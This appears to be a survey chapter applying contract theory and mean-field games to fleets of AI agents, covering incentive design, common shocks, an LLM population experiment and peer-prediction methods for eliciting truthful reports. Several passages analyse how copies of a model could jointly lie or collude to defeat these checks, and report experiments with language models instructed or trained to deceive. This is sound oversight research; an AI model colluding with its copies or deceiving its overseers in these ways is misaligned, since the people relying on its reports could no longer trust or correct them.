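Suppose a tenth of the agents are toolmakers, who maintain tools that everyone uses. G = 1 for a toolmaker's effect on every agent, and G = 0 for the effects of all other agents. At the start, the toolmakers' Q is 2.05, while the other agents' Q is always 1. The toolmakers should therefore work about twice as hard at first and earn 1.20 on average, compared with 0.50 for the others. The principal's profit is 0.570 per agent, compared with 0.554 if she must offer everyone the same contract. Giving the toolmakers a separate contract changes their incentives a great deal but adds only 3% to her profit, because they are a small part of the fleet.

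Alonso Alvarez and colleagues also prove that a principal with N agents who uses a contract calculated for the continuum does worse than she would with the best contract for her finite fleet by at most an amount proportional to 1/N. They accommodate different kinds of agents by treating an agent's type as one more random variable, so the representative agent is a random draw from the whole population.

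*Finite-State Contract Theory with a Principal and a Field of Agents* (Carmona and Wang, 2018) models output as a finite set of states instead of a continuous quantity. Each agent is always in one state, and its effort changes how fast it moves between states. The population's distribution is then the share of agents in each state. When transition rates are linear, costs are quadratic and agents are risk-neutral about the final payment, Carmona and Wang reduce the principal's problem to ordinary differential equations. Some run forward from the initial shares and the others backward from the final payoffs. Their numerical example is the containment of an epidemic.

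AI agents that alternate between making progress and being stuck fit this description. Suppose an agent produces 1 per day while it makes progress and gets stuck on average once per day of progress. While stuck, it recovers at a rate a per day, at a cost of a²/2 per day. In the long run it is stuck for a share 1/(1 + a) of the time, and the principal's profit per agent is (a − a²/2)/(1 + a) per day. Profit is highest when a is 0.73, which leaves 58% of the agents stuck at any moment. To induce this rate, the principal promises an agent that is making progress a value 0.73 higher than one that is stuck.

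### Computing incentives through the limit

Most practical problems have no such formulas. Corecco and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, developed an algorithm called AMID (adjoint mean-field incentive design) that searches for good incentives numerically. The principal chooses parameters θ, which could be prices, payments or the weights of a neural network that sets them. She wants to maximise

g(θ, L), where L is the distribution of states and actions in a mean-field equilibrium under θ.

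The function g could be revenue or the absence of congestion. Each round of the algorithm starts with the current θ and lets a simulated population adapt to it. In a few hundred small steps, the representative agent shifts towards actions with higher payoffs given what the population is doing, and the population shifts with it. The algorithm then works backwards through these steps to calculate how a small change in θ would have changed g, and adjusts θ accordingly. Standard software for such calculations stores every intermediate result. AMID recomputes many of them instead, which reduced the memory needed for an auction with 25 rounds from 16,960 to 826 megabytes.

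The main theorem applies when N real agents all use the policy that AMID found for the continuum. No agent can gain more than a constant times 1/√N by changing its policy alone, and the principal's result falls short of the predicted one by at most another constant times 1/√N. Quadrupling the number of agents therefore halves both bounds. Chance fluctuations usually shrink at the same rate. If each agent independently chooses an action with probability 50%, the share that chooses it has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points with 100 agents and 1.6 with 1,000.

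The theorem requires rewards and transitions to vary smoothly with the population's distribution. It also requires the agents' next states to be independent of one another, given everyone's current states and actions. Agents can still affect one another through the distribution, but an unusually hard batch of tasks that slows all the agents at once violates the independence requirement.

Corecco and colleagues prove a second theorem for auctions, where transitions are not independent because one bidder's win is another's loss. The error still shrinks like 1/√N, although in the worst case the constant grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If a fixed number of N similar bidders win, the correlation between two bidders' wins is −1/(N − 1), or about −0.001 with 1,000 bidders. The theorem does not extend the result to common shocks, because the correlation they cause does not fade like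 this as the population grows.

Corecco and colleagues first tested AMID on a standard problem in which people on a beach want to be near a bar but away from crowds. The principal could charge up to 0.5 for each spot. The prices AMID found spread the crowd out, and raising the limit to 0.8 spread it more evenly. No one could gain more than 0.02 by moving alone. A firm could price shared computing time for its agents in the same way.

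In the auctions, a neural network with about 200,000 parameters set the number of goods sold in each round and what the winners paid. It earned more than a first-price auction, where winners pay what they bid, and more than networks trained with three simpler search methods. The improvement was much smaller when the rules could not respond to the bids, which suggests that much of the gain came from adapting to them.

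With only about 100 bidders, simulated revenue was already very close to the continuum prediction. Corecco and colleagues also fixed the policies of 999 bidders and used reinforcement learning to train one more to beat them, but it never earned more than the equilibrium policy would have. The training may have missed a better policy, and the bidders were simple simulated agents, not language models. The test also let only one bidder change its policy, and the 1/√N bound covers only that kind of deviation.

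## Common shocks and common policies in large populations

Contract theory deals well with common shocks, which violate the assumption that agents' luck is independent. But its solution relies on agents deciding separately, an assumption that a common policy violates.

### A risk that does not average out

In the earlier example, the principal's profit has a variance of 4, and so a risk premium of 2, when one agent does all the work. Dividing the work among 1,000 agents with independent luck reduces the premium to 0.002. If the agents' results instead have a correlation of 0.75, the variance of the average across N agents is 3 + 1/N. The premium is then 1.505 with 100 agents and 1.5005 with 1,000, and it never falls below 1.5.

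If agents' luck is independent, the share of a very large population that finishes its tasks on time is a fixed number. A common shock can make that share vary however many agents there are, so it might be 90% in a good week and 60% in a bad one. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) points out that common randomness can keep even an infinite population correlated.

Élie, Hubert and colleagues (2020), in *Mean-field moral hazard for optimal energy demand response management*, designed contracts for such a population. The principal is an electricity producer who pays a continuum of similar households to use less power than usual for a few hours. A household's deviation from its usual consumption, X, changes by

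dX = −α dt + σ√β dW + σ° dW°.

α is the household's effort to use less, and β starts at 1 and falls if the household makes its consumption steadier. Both efforts are costly. W is random variation specific to the household, and W° is the weather, which affects every household. Before any household makes an effort, the correlation between two households is σ°²/(σ² + σ°²). The producer can read the meters but cannot observe the efforts, and privacy rules let her use other households' data only in aggregate. A household's pay can therefore depend on its own consumption and on the distribution of everyone else's.

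### Why others' results can stand in for the shock

The linear model with a common shock, x_i = e_i + θ + ε_i, shows how such a contract works. For a very large population, let the principal pay

a + b(x_i − x̄) + s(x̄ − m),

where x̄ is the average output and m is the average effort she expects.

1. No single agent can change x̄, so each chooses e = b, whatever the weight s.
2. All the agents do the same, so m = b. Their individual luck averages out, which leaves x̄ = m + θ.
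3. The principal can therefore calculate the shock as θ = x̄ − m. Substituting this into the contract gives a + b(x_i − m − θ) + sθ, which depends only on the agent's own result and the shock.

The principal can infer the shock because she knows how much effort her contract induces. Élie and colleagues prove that, in their model, a producer who could write the weather directly into the contract would get the same effort and profit as one who uses the other households' consumption.

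The weight s determines who bears the shock. If R is the principal's aversion to risk in her average profit per agent and r is the agents' risk aversion, the shock costs the two sides together

½rs²Var(θ) + ½R(1 − s)²Var(θ).

The cost of the common risk is smallest when the agents' share of the shock is s = R/(r + R), where r is the agents' risk aversion and R is the principal's. A risk-neutral principal sets s to zero and bears the whole shock. With r = R = 1 and a shock variance of 3, the best s is 1/2, and sharing the risk halves its cost from 1.5 to 0.75. Adding agents would not reduce the cost further. In the electricity model, the producer and the households are about equally averse to risk, and the best contract leaves households with 51% of the weather risk.

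Élie and colleagues compared this contract with an ordinary one based only on a household's own consumption. They took their parameters from work by Aïd, Possamaï and Touzi, who had studied a large pricing trial in London.

| Largest gain over ordinary contracts | Risk-neutral producer | Producer with the calibrated risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Producer's utility | 50% | 15% |
| Effort to reduce average consumption | 50% | 30% |
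| Reduction in the variance of consumption | 4% | 3% |

These figures are upper limits calculated from the model, and nobody has tested the contract on real households. The two contracts are identical without a common shock, and the gain in utility grows with the share of the variance that the weather explains. That gain reaches 50% only when the weather explains all the variance, which means a correlation of 1. The gain in steadiness is largest when the weather explains about half the variance, since a household cannot reduce the variation that the weather causes.

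The formula for the linear contract, b = 1/(1 + rcV), explains most of the gain in effort. With the calibrated parameters, rcV is about 0.44, so a risk-neutral producer's ordinary contract gives households 69% of the ideal incentive. If all the noise comes from the weather, the new contract removes that noise and can give them 100%, an increase of 44%. If half the noise comes from the weather, the increase is about 20%.

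A risk-averse producer gains less because her ordinary contract already gives households 77% of the ideal incentive. Paying households for their own results shifts some of the weather risk onto them, which she wants because she is risk-averse. The new contract lets her choose the incentive and the division of risk separately. If she is five times as risk-averse as in the calibration and the weather explains half the variance, households make less effort in the later hours under the new contract than under the ordinary one. Her utility is still higher under the new contract.

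The new contract helps only by shielding households from weather risk, so it has no advantage if they do not mind risk. The percentages therefore do not apply to AI agents, for which the benefit of removing a common shock is a less noisy training signal.

### When the whole population deviates

The principal can infer the shock from x̄ only if the agents exert the effort she expects. If every copy in a fleet lowers its effort by 0.2, the average also falls by 0.2, and she concludes that the shock was worse than it was. Each copy loses only 0.2s in pay, which is zero if she is risk-neutral. If she had measured the shock directly, each would have lost 0.2b. A contract based on others' results is therefore equivalent to one based on the shock when a single agent deviates, but not when the agents deviate together. This is the earlier formula b(1 − κ) with κ = 1, since every peer is a copy. As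 with tournaments, the remedy is a measure that the fleet cannot influence, such as weather station readings for the electricity producer.

Mean-field theory has a separate solution concept for each kind of deviation. Let J(π, m) be the payoff from following policy π in a population with distribution m.

- In a mean-field game, the equilibrium policy π̂ maximises J(π, m̂), where m̂ is the distribution that arises when everyone follows π̂. An agent that considers another policy takes m̂ as fixed.
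- In mean-field control, the optimal policy maximises J(π, m^π), where m^π is the distribution that arises when everyone follows π. Every change of policy also changes the distribution.

*Mean Field Game and Control for Switching Hybrid Systems* (2024) defines the game's equilibrium in the same way. The survey *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022) describes the solution of a mean field game as a Nash equilibrium and the solution of a mean field control problem as a social optimum.

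The same reward can lead to different behaviour under the two concepts. In the earlier example of shared computing time, agents that keep all their output ignore how they slow each other down in the game, so they choose an effort of 2/3 and earn 0.222 each. In the control problem, effort is 1/2 and each agent earns 0.25.

The control solution is better for everyone, but it is unstable if agents can deviate alone. *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa* (Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues, 2023) defines the price of instability as the most that one agent can gain by deviating from the control solution. It also studies populations in which a share p of the agents deviates while the rest follow the planner's policy. The results for the computing example follow.

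| Share that deviates | Deviators' effort | Average effort | Deviator's payoff | Payoff of an agent that complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.281 | 0.250 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.272 | 0.244 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.245 | 0.225 |
| All | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.222 | – |

The price of instability is 0.031. Once half the agents deviate, the deviators earn less than they would if everyone complied, but still more than the agents that comply.

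When the agents are copies of one model, the game corresponds to training that credits each attempt separately. It also describes deployed copies that each work out their best action given what the others are doing. Control corresponds to selecting between whole versions of the model and, after deployment, to a developer testing a new prompt on every copy at once.

A principal who picks the wrong description can make things worse. In the game, a charge of 1/4 per unit of effort makes agents account for the congestion they cause and lowers effort to the ideal 1/2. If the developer already selects policies by their effect on the whole fleet, that selection accounts for congestion without the charge. Adding the charge then lowers effort to 0.375 and the payoff before the charge to 0.234.

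Carmona and colleagues also consider phasing in such a correction, because a sudden change in agents' costs is often impractical. They give each agent an objective that combines its individual payoff with the social payoff, which has weight λ. In the computing example, effort is then 2/(3 + λ), which falls smoothly from 0.67 at λ = 0 to 0.57 at λ = 1/2 and 0.50 at λ = 1. They prove that the equilibrium in their own model also changes continuously with λ. If AI agents behaved this way, a principal could adjust incentives in small steps and watch the results.

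### A population that moves in jumps

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether a population of language models responds this smoothly. Qian published the predictions and decision rules before running the experiment. Each population had 20 agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8. In each of 18 rounds, every agent chose one of 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15, after seeing each position's payoff and where its neighbours were. The first six rounds were a warm-up.

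The principal wants the agents at position 0, the target. Two levers influence them:

- The incentive g pays g(12 − |k − 12|) at position k. This is zero at the target and reaches its peak of 12g at position 12, so it draws agents away from the target.
- The control bonus γ is paid only at the target.

Agents also earned a bonus of 1 for choosing the same position as their neighbours. Each agent saw the positions under its own shuffled labels, so a shared preference for a particular label could not help the agents coordinate.

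Qian wanted to test a mean-field formula in which the population's average distance from the target is proportional to Vg/γ, where V is the variance of the agents' positions. Under this formula, a slightly larger control bonus always brings the population slightly closer to the target. The formula applies only if the agents remain spread out, so Qian required V to be at least 5.31, a quarter of its value when agents are scattered at random. Qian ran every combination of three values of g and three of γ with eight random seeds, for 72 runs in total.

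Diversity collapsed in every run. The largest V was 4.85 and the median was 0.00, so in a typical run nearly all 20 agents chose the same position. None of the nine combinations met the requirement, so by the preregistered criteria the experiment could not test the formula. The results still show a clear pattern when sorted by the ratio of the control bonus to the peak incentive.

| γ | g | γ/(12g) | Average distance from target | Runs that ended near the target |
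|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.08 | 12.0 | 0 of 8 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 11.9 | 0 of 8 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 0 of 8 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 10.2 | 1 of 8 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 10.6 | 1 of 8 |
| 18 | 2 | 0.75 | 10.6 | 1 of 8 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0 | 8 of 8 |
| 18 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0 | 8 of 8 |
| 18 | 0.25 | 6.0 | 0 | 8 of 8 |

When the control bonus was at least twice the peak incentive, every agent was at the target in every measured round. When it was a quarter of the peak incentive or less, the populations gathered at or near position 12. Qian places the jump between these outcomes at γ = 12g, where the bonus equals the peak incentive. The jump should occur there if agents choose the position with the highest reward, but no combination had a ratio of bonus to peak incentive between 0.75 and 2, so the experiment does not locate it exactly.

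For ratios of about 0.7, the outcome depended on the random seed. With γ = 6 and g = 0.7, seven populations settled between positions 10 and 15, and the eighth settled almost exactly at the target. The average distance of 10.6 therefore combines two very different outcomes. The same seed produced the exception in all three combinations near the boundary, which suggests that the set-up fixed by the seed, such as the shuffled labels, mattered. But when Qian raised γ from 6 to 6.5, the population with that seed went to position 12, so chance in the model's answers probably mattered too.

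Payoffs alone may not explain the exception. If an agent receives a single bonus however many neighbours it matches, an agent at the target earns 7 but could earn 8.4 by moving alone to position 12. Either the bonus adds up over several neighbours, or the agents tend to follow one another more than their payoffs justify.

Another part of Qian's experiment shows how an early accident can have a lasting effect. Agents bet against each other for a shared pool of wealth, and two of them always saw the same signal. In theory, these two should have finished equally rich, but they did so in only two of the four markets that Qian could score. They often staked everything on one outcome, so a single round in which they bet differently could leave one permanently richer than the other.

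### What small steps can reveal

A standard model of choice suggests why copies might respond in jumps. Suppose an agent picks option B over option A with probability

1/(1 + e^(−d/T)),

where d is how much more B pays and T measures the randomness in the choice. As d rises from −1 to 1, the share of agents that choose B rises from 45% to 55% if T = 5, and from practically nobody to practically everybody if T = 0.1. A human workforce usually resembles the first case, because people differ in their circumstances and switch at different points. Copies that read the same table of payoffs and choose consistently resemble the second.

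For such a population, a small change in an incentive usually has no effect. A principal who raises a bonus by 5% and sees no response may conclude that bonuses do not work, even though another increase would have changed the whole fleet's behaviour. Numerical methods that follow the slope of the results, such as AMID, have the same problem, because the slope is zero on both sides of the jump. It is better to try widely separated values first, find the two between which behaviour changes, and then choose a value well past the jump. Repeated runs also matter, because if one run in eight ends differently, the principal needs 23 runs for a 95% chance of seeing that outcome at least once.

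Qian also tested small steps, starting from a control bonus of γ = 6 and an incentive of g = 0.7. Raising the control bonus by 0.5 did not bring the populations closer to the target, while lowering the incentive by 0.5 brought all eight exactly to it. Qian calls this result exploratory because the preregistered noise threshold could not be calculated. The comparison is also uneven. A change of 0.5 is 8% of the control bonus but 71% of the incentive, so only the change in the incentive was large enough to cross the boundary.

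The experiment made a collapse of diversity more likely by giving all agents the same payoffs and a bonus for gathering in one place. In a real fleet, different tasks, permissions or costs would give the copies different switching points, which could make the average response smoother. Separate agents that all calculated correctly would also have chosen the same position, and the experiment included no mixture of models for comparison, so the collapse may reflect the identical payoffs as much as the shared policy.

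Two earlier attempts with a 1.5-billion-parameter model did not produce a smooth response either. In one, the incentive's effect was too small to distinguish from noise. In the other, the agents stayed scattered almost at random whatever the incentives were. The jumps may therefore depend on a model's ability to work out which choice has the highest payoff. Qian has observed them in only one model, in one simple game with 20 agents.

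The payoffs also appeared only in the prompt, so the experiment shows how deployed copies respond to stated incentives, not how training changes a policy. Each population started afresh under fixed incentives, so it remains unknown whether a fleet that has already settled on one behaviour would switch at the same point when the principal changes the incentives, or would need a larger change.

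## Getting truthful reports from agents who know the same things

A principal often needs information from her agents as well as effort. They may know what a job will cost or whether a piece of code is safe, and she may be unable to check what they tell her. But if two agents know related things, each report is evidence about whether the other is true, and she can base their rewards on how consistent the reports are.

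### Side bets

Suppose two agents each have a job that costs either 6 or 10, with equal probability. Each agent knows the cost of its own job, and the principal reimburses whatever cost it reports. An agent whose job costs 6 gains 4 by reporting 10, so if the principal cannot check the reports, she overpays by 2 per job on average.

Let q be the probability that the two jobs cost the same, and suppose that it is above 1/2. The principal adds a side bet in which each agent wins A if the two reports match and loses B if they differ. As long as the other agent is honest, a true report matches with probability q and a false one with probability 1 − q. She wants the bet to cost an honest agent nothing on average and a liar K:

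qA − (1 − q)B = 0

(1 − q)A − qB = −K.

The solution is

A = K(1 − q)/(2q − 1) and B = Kq/(2q − 1).

| q | Win on a match | Loss on a mismatch | Standard deviation of an honest agent's winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 24.5K | 25.5K | 25.0K |
| 0.8 | 0.33K | 1.33K | 0.67K |
| 0.95 | 0.06K | 1.06K | 0.24K |
| 1 | 0 | K | 0 |

In the example, K must be at least 4, which is what an agent gains by lying. With K = 4 and q = 0.8, an agent wins 1.33 or loses 5.33 on the bet. On average, an honest agent breaks even and a liar loses what it gains by overcharging. The principal pays only what the jobs cost on average, as she would if she knew the costs. The gap between winning and losing is K/(2q − 1), and when the costs are equally likely, 2q − 1 is the correlation ρ between the agents' costs. Any positive correlation is enough in theory, but the stakes grow as 1/ρ.

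Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean developed this idea for auctions, where the bidders know what the goods are worth to them and the seller does not. Their *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (1985) gave sufficient conditions for a seller to extract the bidders' entire surplus. Their *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988) characterised all the environments in which a seller can do as well as if she knew every bidder's willingness to pay. Whether she can depends on whether she can construct suitable lotteries, the side bets of the example. With more than two types of agent, she needs for each type a bet that breaks even under that type's beliefs about the others and loses under every other type's beliefs. Such a bet exists unless the type's beliefs are a weighted average of the other types' beliefs.

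### Where the bets fail

The bets separate agents only by what they believe about one another. If two agents have different costs but the same beliefs, every bet looks equally good to both. Earlier work had found that full extraction is possible in almost all models with a fixed, finite number of types. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, instead consider families of models in which any mixture of two possible models is also possible. If beliefs fail to reveal preferences in even one model of the family, they also fail to do so in any mixture that includes it, and full extraction is then typically impossible.

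Even where suitable bets exist, agents may be unable or unwilling to take them. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites a result by Robert that full extraction fails if bidders dislike risk or have limited liability. In the table, with K = 4 and q = 0.51, an honest agent's winnings have a standard deviation of 100, on a job that costs at most 10. An agent that dislikes risk would want compensation for this, which would cost the principal more than the 2 per job she hoped to save.

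Limited liability removes the benefit entirely in this example. If an agent can never end up with a loss, the principal must pay at least 10 to any agent that reports 10, whatever the other agent reports. An agent with a cheap job can always get 4 by lying, so the principal has to give it 4 for telling the truth. A training reward can be negative, but a developer may limit its range. If the highest and lowest values of the bet can differ by at most R, the largest average loss the bet can impose on a liar is (2q − 1)R, which is 2% of R at q = 0.51.

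The last limit is that agents can lie together. If both always report 10, their reports always match, so each wins A on top of anything it gains by overcharging. At q = 0.51 and K = 4, A is 98 per job. Agents that decide separately could also get stuck reporting 10, because an agent that expects the other to report 10 would lose the bet by reporting 6.

At q = 1, the threat of a fine of K for disagreeing deters any single agent from lying, and honest agents bear no risk, but the bets don't deter agents who all lie together. Copies that read the same evidence are roughly in this situation. If training leads them to overstate costs, they do so together, so their reports still match, nobody pays the fine, and each copy with a low-cost job keeps the 4.

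### Peer prediction

An agent with nothing to gain from lying may still have no reason to look carefully. People who review products or research proposals are usually in this position, as are AI models that review other models' work. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes peer prediction, a way to reward such reviewers without knowing the correct answer.

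In their example, a product is good or bad with equal probability. A rater has a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones, so 65% of experiences are good. Paying raters for agreeing with each other fails to elicit truthful reports here. After a bad experience, a rater still thinks the next rater has a 54% chance of a good one, so it would report a good experience to match.

Miller and colleagues instead treat each report as a prediction. The principal uses the first rater's report to calculate the probability of each possible report from a second rater. She then pays the first rater the logarithm of the probability she gave to the report the second rater actually makes. The logarithm is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster expects the highest payment when it gives the probabilities it believes. A report of a good experience implies a 71% chance that the second report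 will be good, and a report of a bad one implies 54%. After a bad experience, a rater therefore expects a payment of −0.69 if it reports honestly and about −0.76 if it does not. The rater does not have to calculate anything, provided it trusts the principal to calculate the probabilities correctly.

The principal multiplies the scores to reward effort. In the example, a rater that tries the product expects a score of −0.632, and one that reports a good experience without trying it expects −0.656. If trying the product costs 1, the principal must multiply the scores by at least 41.5 to make trying it worthwhile. The pay for a good report then varies by 37 depending on what the second rater reports. Adding a constant keeps all payments positive. Scoring each rater against many others and averaging the results removes the risk from the others' individual luck, but not the risk that the product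 itself is unusual, which is a common shock.

Honesty is not the only equilibrium here. If every rater always reports a good experience, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, which is better than the −0.63 that honest raters get, and nobody has to try the product. Miller and colleagues suggest making each rater fund another's payment, so that the payments add up to zero. The raters as a group then neither gain nor lose by lying together, so copies that change their reports together earn no more from honest reports than from uninformative ones.

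*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on the use of AI agents in economic theory research, describes a failed attempt to apply peer prediction. One of its methods tried to reward honest grading by comparing each grade with a residual calculated from the other grades. The method's internal reviewer rejected the idea because the residual was independent of the grader's private information, so that information could not help the grader predict it. Peer prediction depends on what agents have in common, so it fails when that is removed, as it is in relative pay.

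A rater may also have reason to lie when it knows something about the other rater that it cannot report. Miller and colleagues compare this to Canice Prendergast's model of yes-men, employees who say what they expect the boss to think. Copies know a lot about one another. Suppose a copy has a bad experience but is 95% sure that the other copy will report a good one, perhaps because it knows that the model tends to overlook this kind of fault. If the principal still uses her original probabilities, the copy expects to do better with a false report (−0.39) than with a truthful one (−0.63). Miller and colleagues propose asking for the extra information as well, so that nothing the rater holds back would help to predict the other's report.

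### Agreement without truth

Peer prediction rewards an agent for reporting what it believes, even if that belief is wrong. The principal cannot tell the following two pairs of agents apart. In each pair, both agents judge whether a claim is true, and true and false claims are equally common.

| | Separate errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| How an agent reaches its judgement | It is right 90% of the time, independently of the other | Both rely on one source that is right 60% of the time, and each reads it correctly 90% of the time |
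| How often the two agree | 82% | 82% |
| How often one agent is right | 90% | 58% |
| How often they are right when they agree | 99% | 60% |

Since q is 0.82 for both pairs, the principal would offer them the same bets and scores, and the agents would have equally good reasons to be honest. But the second pair would be honestly reporting information from an unreliable source. No payment based on the two reports alone can correct this, because the reports have the same distribution in both cases.

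The measurements of correlated errors suggest that language models are often in the second position. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for the probability that a whole panel agrees on one wrong answer.

When only some of the agents share an error, the principal can learn more by also asking them what the others will answer. Dražen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum rewards an answer for being more common than the agents predicted. Suppose 60% of a group give a tempting wrong answer and 40% give the right one. The agents that know the right answer may also know that many others will choose the wrong one, while those that choose the wrong one expect nearly everyone to agree with them. If the predictions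 for the right answer average 20%, the minority gets the higher reward, because the right answer scores ln(0.4/0.2), or 0.69, and the wrong one scores ln(0.6/0.8), or −0.29.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) turns this into a training reward for a group of responses to the same prompt. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of the group's answers. The answer earns the score above, and the prediction earns a second score for accuracy. In a small group, the second score creates a distortion because each response's own answer is part of what it predicts. In a group of eight, that answer is an eighth of the total, so a response could score better by overstating how common its own answer is. If the two scores have equal weight, the distortion cancels exactly, and the honest prediction scores best in any group of two or more.

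With equal weights, the rewards in a group also add up to zero. A group that unanimously gives a false answer and correctly predicts this gets zero reward for every response, and so does a group that is unanimously right. The method can find a correct answer that some of the responses contain, but like GRPO it provides no training signal once they all agree.

### Peer prediction between language models

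Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models on questions that no available judge can reliably mark. Several participants answer a question, and a separate model, the expert, tries to predict one participant's answer with and without seeing another's. The participant whose answer the expert sees, called the source, earns

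log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the probability that the expert gives to the target's answer from 0.2 to 0.4, the source earns 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the source loses 0.69. A participant's total is the sum of these scores over all targets and experts.

Subtracting the second term solves a problem with the earlier log score. When every participant always gives the same answer, the expert can predict it without help, so everyone scores zero. When participants are honest and the expert's probabilities are correct, the average score is the mutual information between two answers, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. In Miller and colleagues' product example, honest participants average 0.015, compared with zero if they always give the same answer. No participant can raise the average score by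 distorting its answer, because processing a signal never adds information. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher score.

However, agents may earn the same scores in another equilibrium. If every rater in the product example swaps good and bad, each report reveals as much about the others as before, and an expert that has learned about the swap gives the same scores. Copies that all lie by the same rule can likewise score as well as if they had told the truth.

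The proof also assumes that participants and experts share the same prior beliefs. Qiu and colleagues relax this assumption in a second theorem, under which honesty is approximately optimal if there are enough participants and experts and their priors are drawn independently from one population. The number required depends on how strongly answers can be related and how much priors can differ. For example, with four possible answers, a tolerance of 0.1, 95% confidence, and bounds on these two quantities that add up to 1, the formula requires 720 participants and 720 experts. Copies of one model do not help reach this number, because they all have the same prior.

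The training experiment was much smaller. Its participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion parameters), one of them instructed to deceive, and its only expert was SmolLM-135M (135 million parameters). Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 domains, made them all free-form and hid the correct answers from the training procedure. They first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores to answers with low ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, and more than training on the verdicts of an AI judge did, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

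The result is striking given how weak the expert was. But most participants were not instructed to deceive, so the procedure had honest answers to choose from and honest peers to score them against. The result does not show that a fleet in which every copy already deceives could correct itself this way.

#### Weak experts

In further tests, Qiu and colleagues compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model, using experts with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. The scores distinguished the two versions better when the participants were much larger than the expert, including when they were more than 100 times its size. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror and the participant to a witness. A weak juror depends on the witness, so the witness's honesty affects its predictions more than it would affect those of a capable juror, who can work out the answer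 alone. AI judges, by contrast, did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size.

A trait that is an advantage in a weak expert can be a disadvantage in a strong one. A separate test of participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters measured how well scores predicted whether answers were correct.

| Size of expert or judge | Correlation with correctness, peer prediction | Correlation with correctness, AI judge |
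|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, correct answers tended to get lower peer prediction scores than incorrect ones. All the correlations between score and correctness are small, partly because a continuous score can only correlate weakly with a yes-or-no outcome. When Qiu and colleagues averaged over whole domains, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

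An expert's size doesn't reliably predict how well it will work either. With Qwen2.5-7B as the participant, the honest version outscored the deceptive one on 79% of questions when SmolLM-360M was the expert, but on only 44% when Qwen2.5-3B was. Qwen2.5-7B did well as an expert for smaller participants, with the honest version ahead on 81% of questions when the participant was the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing candidate experts on a small set of tasks with known answers, so the principal still needs some answers of her own.

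#### When deception becomes the majority

Peer prediction might simply reward answers that resemble the majority's. Qiu and colleagues tested this with participants from different model families and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, and weak experts still did well. They found the same pattern with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without instructions to deceive.

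The results were less consistent when they varied the number of deceptive participants among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Deceptive participants | Mistral-7B as expert | SmolLM-360M as expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | Favours honesty | Favours honesty |
| 2 of 4 | Favours deception | Favours honesty |
| 3 of 4 | Favours deception | Mixed results |

With Mistral-7B, the scores favored deceptive answers over honest ones once half the participants were deceptive, whereas with SmolLM-360M they stopped clearly favoring either only when three of the four were deceptive. Even then, a participant that switched to deception while the others kept their answers generally lowered its own score.

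The set-up may explain the difference, though Qiu and colleagues did not test this. Before each prediction, the expert reads three earlier questions and the source's and target's answers. A more capable expert may learn from these examples that both participants tend to lie, and may then use one lie to predict the next. A weaker expert may rely more on the ordinary connections between true statements.

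The theorems and the switching test both consider a single participant that deviates alone, and Qiu and colleagues say that collusion needs further research. They did not test the case where all four participants are deceptive, which is the critical one for copies that share a policy.

### Choosing who investigates what

When a principal sends agents to gather information, she can also decide how closely related their questions are. Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2024), in *Managing Information Production in Teams*, study this choice. Their questions lie on a line from 0 to 1 and could be, for example, whether to advertise in each of many markets. Each question has the answer A or B. Two questions at a distance d have the same answer with probability

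q = ½ + ½e^(−λd),

where λ determines how quickly the similarity fades. The principal knows the answer at 0. Each agent can discover the answer to one question at a cost of c, or guess for free. The principal then answers every other question in the same way as the nearest one she knows about, and loses 1 if she gets all of them wrong.

The best contract is a chain. The first agent gets a bonus if its report matches what the principal knows, and every other agent gets one if its report matches that of its neighbour on the side nearer to 0. The bonus has to be slightly more than

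2c × e^(λd), which equals 2c/(2q − 1).

The denominator is the same as in the side bets, because a bonus for matching gives agents less reason to investigate when honest reports often differ. Each agent costs the principal c(1 + e^(λd)) on average, which is at least 2c.

Placing the questions farther apart therefore gives her more information but weakens the agents' incentives. With two agents and λ = 1, the best positions are as follows.

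| Cost of investigating | First agent's question | Second agent's question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 0.316 or more | 0 | 0 |

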